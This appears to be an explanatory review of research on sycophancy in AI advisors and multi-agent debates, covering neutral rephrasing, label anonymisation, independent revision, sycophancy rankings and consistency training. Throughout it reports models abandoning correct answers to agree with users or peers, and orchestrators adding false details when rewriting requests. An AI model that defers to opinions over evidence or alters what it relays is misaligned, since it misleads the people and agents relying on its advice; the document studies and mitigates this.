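A popular check for overcorrection is too weak because it gives the model a correct answer without any evidence. An advisor that believes whatever it hears would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and added the right answer as the user's tentative opinion. One of its trained models accepted 79.6% of these corrections. *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024) similarly tests whether models that read images accept a correction offered only as a user's opinion.

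The trade-off may be less severe when models can reason before they answer. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to answer at once, Lee altered its internal activations to make it hold its ground. This cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of mistakes it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. In a separate analysis, Lee found that internal signals associated with correcting a mistake also helped predict when a model would abandon a right answer, but only when its reply was cut short. An advisor that has time to reason may therefore be able to become less compliant without becoming more stubborn.

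## Trials of ways to keep advice independent

Leaving the asker's view out of a request keeps the advisor from giving way to it, but also from correcting it. Researchers have tested versions of this remedy and several others, mostly on older or smaller models than a developer would now choose as an advisor. In some trials the asker was always wrong, so those trials can't show what harm the remedy does when the asker is right.

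### Turning assertions into questions

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested whether rephrasing an opinion as a question reduces excessive agreement, flattery and similar behaviour in a model's reply. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", and had a model turn each into ten assertions of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored all the replies for this behaviour from 0 to 15.

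Replies to the questions scored close to zero. Replies to assertions scored higher, and the scores rose as the wording went from a plain statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". Some of the gap between questions and assertions may come from the scoring, since a bare question contains no opinion to agree with.

The team then compared three ways of handling the assertions. The table converts their estimates into odds.

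| Remedy | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|
| The model answers "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| The model rewrites the assertion as a question, then answers | 0.38 |
| A second model rewrites it and passes on only the question | 0.19 |

The last version worked best. It also came closest to withholding the asker's view, because the answering model never received the assertion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction.

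That instruction was only a few words long, so a better one might narrow the gap. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used a longer one as a baseline, telling the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushes back. It mentions only users, so a developer using it for an advisor would need to add other agents. A larger limitation of the evidence is that the 40 questions had no right answers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether replies stay factually accurate under their remedy.

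Rewriting an assertion as a question doesn't necessarily make it neutral. The team's method turns "I believe the cache is causing the crash" into "Is the cache causing the crash?", which still names only one possible cause. Adding a tag such as "right?" is worse, because it is an outright request for agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of such tags in 106 models, points out that most sycophancy scores treat zero as the best result. A model that has become biased against the asker's view looks the same as a neutral one on such a scale.

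### A leading request made neutral

Suppose the agent with the crashing invoices writes:

> The cache is returning outdated records and crashing the invoicing program. Of the last 50 records without a price, 40 came from the cache. I plan to clear it every night. Why is it keeping old data?

A neutral version that keeps the evidence might be:

> The invoicing program crashes with a message that a product has no price. Of the last 50 records without a price, 40 came from the cache, which supplies about 80% of all records. The same crash happened one morning when the cache was empty. I've attached the full log, the cache code and the import script. What is the most likely cause, and what test could rule it out?

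The first sentence of the original mixes one observation (the crash) with two inferences (that the records are outdated and that the cache is to blame). The reworded version keeps only the observation. Its final question no longer presupposes a cause, and it is a request for a test, which the agent can run instead of simply trusting the reply.

The count of 40 in 50 also remains, but it needed a comparison. The cache supplies 80% of all records as well as 80% of the bad ones, so the count isn't evidence that the cache is at fault. An agent that already suspected the cache had no particular reason to look up the cache's share of all records. Supplying facts missing from the original request is the hard part of writing a neutral one, and a model that only rephrases sentences can't do it. Attaching the whole log and both pieces of code helps, because the advisor can then look for evidence that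 the agent left out.

A separate model could do the rewriting, but it might change the question, as the orchestrators in Stojanovska and colleagues' study did when they added false details about books. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change a user's meaning. It is safer to have the model rewrite only the agent's own prose and to pass on logs, code and the user's original instructions unchanged.

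### What the advisor can't do without the plan

The neutral request leaves out the plan to clear the cache every night. An advisor that doesn't know about the plan can't say that clearing the cache won't help, or that the program will run slowly each morning until the cache refills. It also has no reason to add that the cache code needs no changes, which was the most useful sentence in the best reply to the original question.

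An agent that hides its opinions from the advisor should still share some of what it intends. The advisor needs to know if nobody may edit the import script before the next release, and which tests the agent has already run. If the agent is about to delete something it can't restore, a prompt warning matters more than an independent diagnosis.

One compromise is for the agent to ask twice. It first sends a neutral request that leaves out its theory and plan, then reveals them and asks what in them conflicts with the advisor's answer. It can also require the advisor to name the evidence behind any change in its answer. The first reply serves as an independent check, while the second fits the advice to the agent's situation. This requires an extra call, and a tool that automatically forwards the whole transcript can't provide the independent first reply.

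The evidence for this order is indirect. Deutsch and Gerard's participants and most of Ni and Zou's models were harder to sway once they had a first answer on record. Asawa and colleagues found a benefit in showing a trained advisor a first attempt, which would be lost if the plan stayed hidden throughout.

### Removing names from messages

Some model has to weigh the blind answer against the asking agent's answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether labels distort this step. In its debates, each agent read its own previous answer and one from another copy of the same model, with labels showing which was its own. In the anonymous version, the agent read the same two answers in random order without labels.

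When the two answers differed, the team counted how often the agent then gave its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). They model the agent's belief in each answer as a number, to which reading an answer adds a weight w. The difference between the two rates is then

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / T

where b_peer and b_own are the agent's beliefs in the two answers beforehand, and T is the sum of all the beliefs and weights. Suppose an agent starts with 3 for its own answer, 2 for its peer's and 1 for a third. If the labels lead it to give its peer's answer a weight of 3 and its own a weight of 1, it adopts the peer's answer 50% of the time and keeps its own 40% of the time. With weights of 2 each, the figures are reversed. The labels alone have turned an agent that leaned toward its own answer into one that leans toward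 its peer's.

The labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, compared with 51% and 49% without them. Removing the labels didn't always balance the choices. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from favouring its peer's answer by 15 percentage points to favouring its own by 16.

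With anonymity, Qwen2.5-32B changed right answers to wrong ones 64.3% less often on those questions, and wrong answers to right ones 14.9% less often. That is a worthwhile tradeoff, and most of the other combinations changed in the same direction. But the anonymous agent still adopted its peer's answer about half the time, which is consistent with Hu and Qu's speaker-free floor.

Names can also carry useful information, because a model that can't tell agents apart can't give more weight to one with a much better record. Choi and colleagues removed only the label, and developers should likewise leave the first answer visible.

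### Several advisors, with and without discussion

An asking agent can also consult several advisors, and the main choice is then whether they should see each other's answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of one small model. In the debate condition, every agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine, then revised its own answer. In a second condition, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead. In a third, each agent revised its answer alone. Each condition ended with a vote after the third round.

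The table shows the percentage of correct answers each method gave on arithmetic with large numbers and on college-level questions in subjects such as physics and logic.

| Problems and model | One agent, one try | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
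| College questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| College questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| College questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate usually beat a single attempt by one agent, but revising alone beat debate in every comparison, and debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. When Ministral agents debated arithmetic problems, those that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, and debate did worse than a single attempt.

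Debate also made the teams look more certain. On the college questions, 90% of the Qwen agents agreed with one another after debating, compared with 82% after revising alone, even though the debating teams were right less often. An asking agent that treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the debating teams more.

These agents had little chance to persuade each other well, because they were small and each saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning. "Revising alone" also used a panel of ten independent answers, so the result supports separate opinions over shared ones, not a single agent over a panel. Voting among copies still can't remove errors they all share.

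Debate did better in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), which used larger models. A single Qwen3-32B answered 66.5% of a broad set of difficult questions correctly. Two copies debating with a Llama 3.3 70B reached 73.0%, or 74.2% when a judge picked the final answer. But on common-sense questions, two-agent debates without a judge did worse than one agent. The paper compared debate only with a single agent, so the gains could come from having three votes as much as from the discussion.

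Yao and colleagues measured what they call *disagreement collapse*, which is how often a debate ends with at least one agent wrong when the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. On the difficult questions, this happened in 63% of such cases with two Qwen agents and 32% with three. The measure counts a debate that ends in disagreement as a failure, which is too harsh for advice, because an unresolved disagreement at least gives the asking agent a reason to check further.

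The team also wrote prompts for eight degrees of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy, and tried every combination. In the worst pairs, both agents were usually very agreeable. The best pairs generally mixed the two types, though in common-sense debates between Qwen and Llama the best pair was two troublemakers. Most of these differences were small. Across 45 combinations of two Qwen agents, accuracy on the common-sense questions ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and the best of 45 results will look good partly by luck. Changing the judge's agreeableness made almost no difference.

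### Sycophancy or persuasion

Yao and colleagues report that agents that abandoned correct answers more often also scored higher for sycophancy (a correlation of 0.90). The sycophancy scores came from a model that read the debates and had been told to look for answers that changed to match others without independent reasoning. The two measures therefore overlap, which makes the strong correlation less informative than it looks.

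Cau and Pansanella (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, based on simulated debates about opinions. Their agents also converged, but they accepted some views much more readily than others, especially views that the framing of the discussion made more agreeable. A purely sycophantic agent, by contrast, should accept whatever its partner thinks. The agents also often made fallacious arguments that changed other agents' opinions.

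The two accounts are partly compatible. If an agent is open to persuasion and bad at judging arguments, its answer depends on something other than the evidence, even if it has no tendency to please. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results fit this fairly well, since relevant reasoning from peers helped no more than unrelated reasoning in five of six comparisons. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because collecting the answers separately prevents both problems, while removing names doesn't protect against a persuasive fallacy. Cau and Pansanella's result about framing is also a reason to send every advisor a neutral request, because advisors who read the same leading question may converge on the answer it suggests without deferring to each other.

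### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

If advisors must read each other's answers, they could at least be told which of their peers tend to agree with the user. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Polite to Disagree* with six open models of between 3 and 32 billion parameters. A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model judged the assertion "correct" or "incorrect". Over five rounds, the models saw one another's latest verdicts and could change their own.

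The researchers first measured each model's sycophancy on a separate set of questions. For one measure, *stance-change sycophancy*, they asked the model each question without a user's opinion. They kept only the questions on which the model's answer differed from the user's, then counted how often the model called the user's answer correct. A model that disagrees with the user on 200 questions and then endorses the user's answer on 30 of them scores 15%. The measure doesn't need an answer key, so it would be useful to an agent whose questions have no known answers. But it doesn't include asking the question again without the user's opinion, so a model that merely answers inconsistently will look somewhat sycophantic.

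In the main experiment, each model saw its peers' verdicts with labels ranging from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The majority's final accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher with these labels than without them, and 14 points higher on 15 new subjects. Without labels, accuracy fell as the discussion went on, and the small Llama models had too much influence. Influence shifted toward the more reliable Qwen models when the labels were shown. Labels based on a single measurement before any discussion worked at least as well as labels that the researchers updated after each round.

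The researchers also ran discussions with labels assigned at random, to test whether any label would reduce sycophancy by acting as a general warning. Random labels did reduce it, though generally by less than the real ones. Some of the 10.5 points may therefore come from the general warning and not from identifying which models to distrust.

This control matters because the user was wrong every time. A model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%, and the explanation of the labels included a strong hint by mentioning agents that "validate the user's incorrect stance". Random labels came with the same hint, so the advantage of the real rankings over random ones is better evidence that the information itself helped. The experiment did not test cases where the user was right. If an orchestrator passed such rankings to its reviewers, they might distrust a sound diagnosis because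 an agreeable colleague had endorsed it.

### Training a model to ignore the asker's view

These remedies all require the developer to control what the advisor reads. *Consistency training* instead changes the advisor so that it gives the same answer whether or not the request states a view. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of it on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

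In the first form, the model answers a plain question. The researchers then add a line to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to still give its original answer. The second form trains the model's internal activations for the altered question to match those for the plain one.

Both forms reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither noticeably harmed accuracy on ordinary questions. The effect was incomplete, at least in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, which avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after the second form. When the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into the model as it read the altered one, it avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, so training achieved less than half of the possible gain. Training on answers from an older model gave worse results than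 training on the model's own answers.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a more recent variant, in which a teacher model reads the plain question while the student reads the same question with the user's wrong suggestion included.

Because the model supplies its own targets, nobody has to write correct answers, but the training also can't improve a bad blind answer. An advisor that would have blamed the cache anyway learns to blame it more consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns of a broader version of this problem in its title, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites research in which such training made existing misbehaviour worse.

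Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy tests don't rule this out, because the user's suggestion was always wrong and never came with evidence. Real requests often put an opinion and the evidence for it in one sentence, such as "I think it's the cache, because the crashes stopped when I switched it off." If a developer deletes that whole sentence to make the plain version, the advisor learns to disregard a test result. The plain version should read "The crashes stopped when I switched the cache off", so that the two versions differ only in the opinion.
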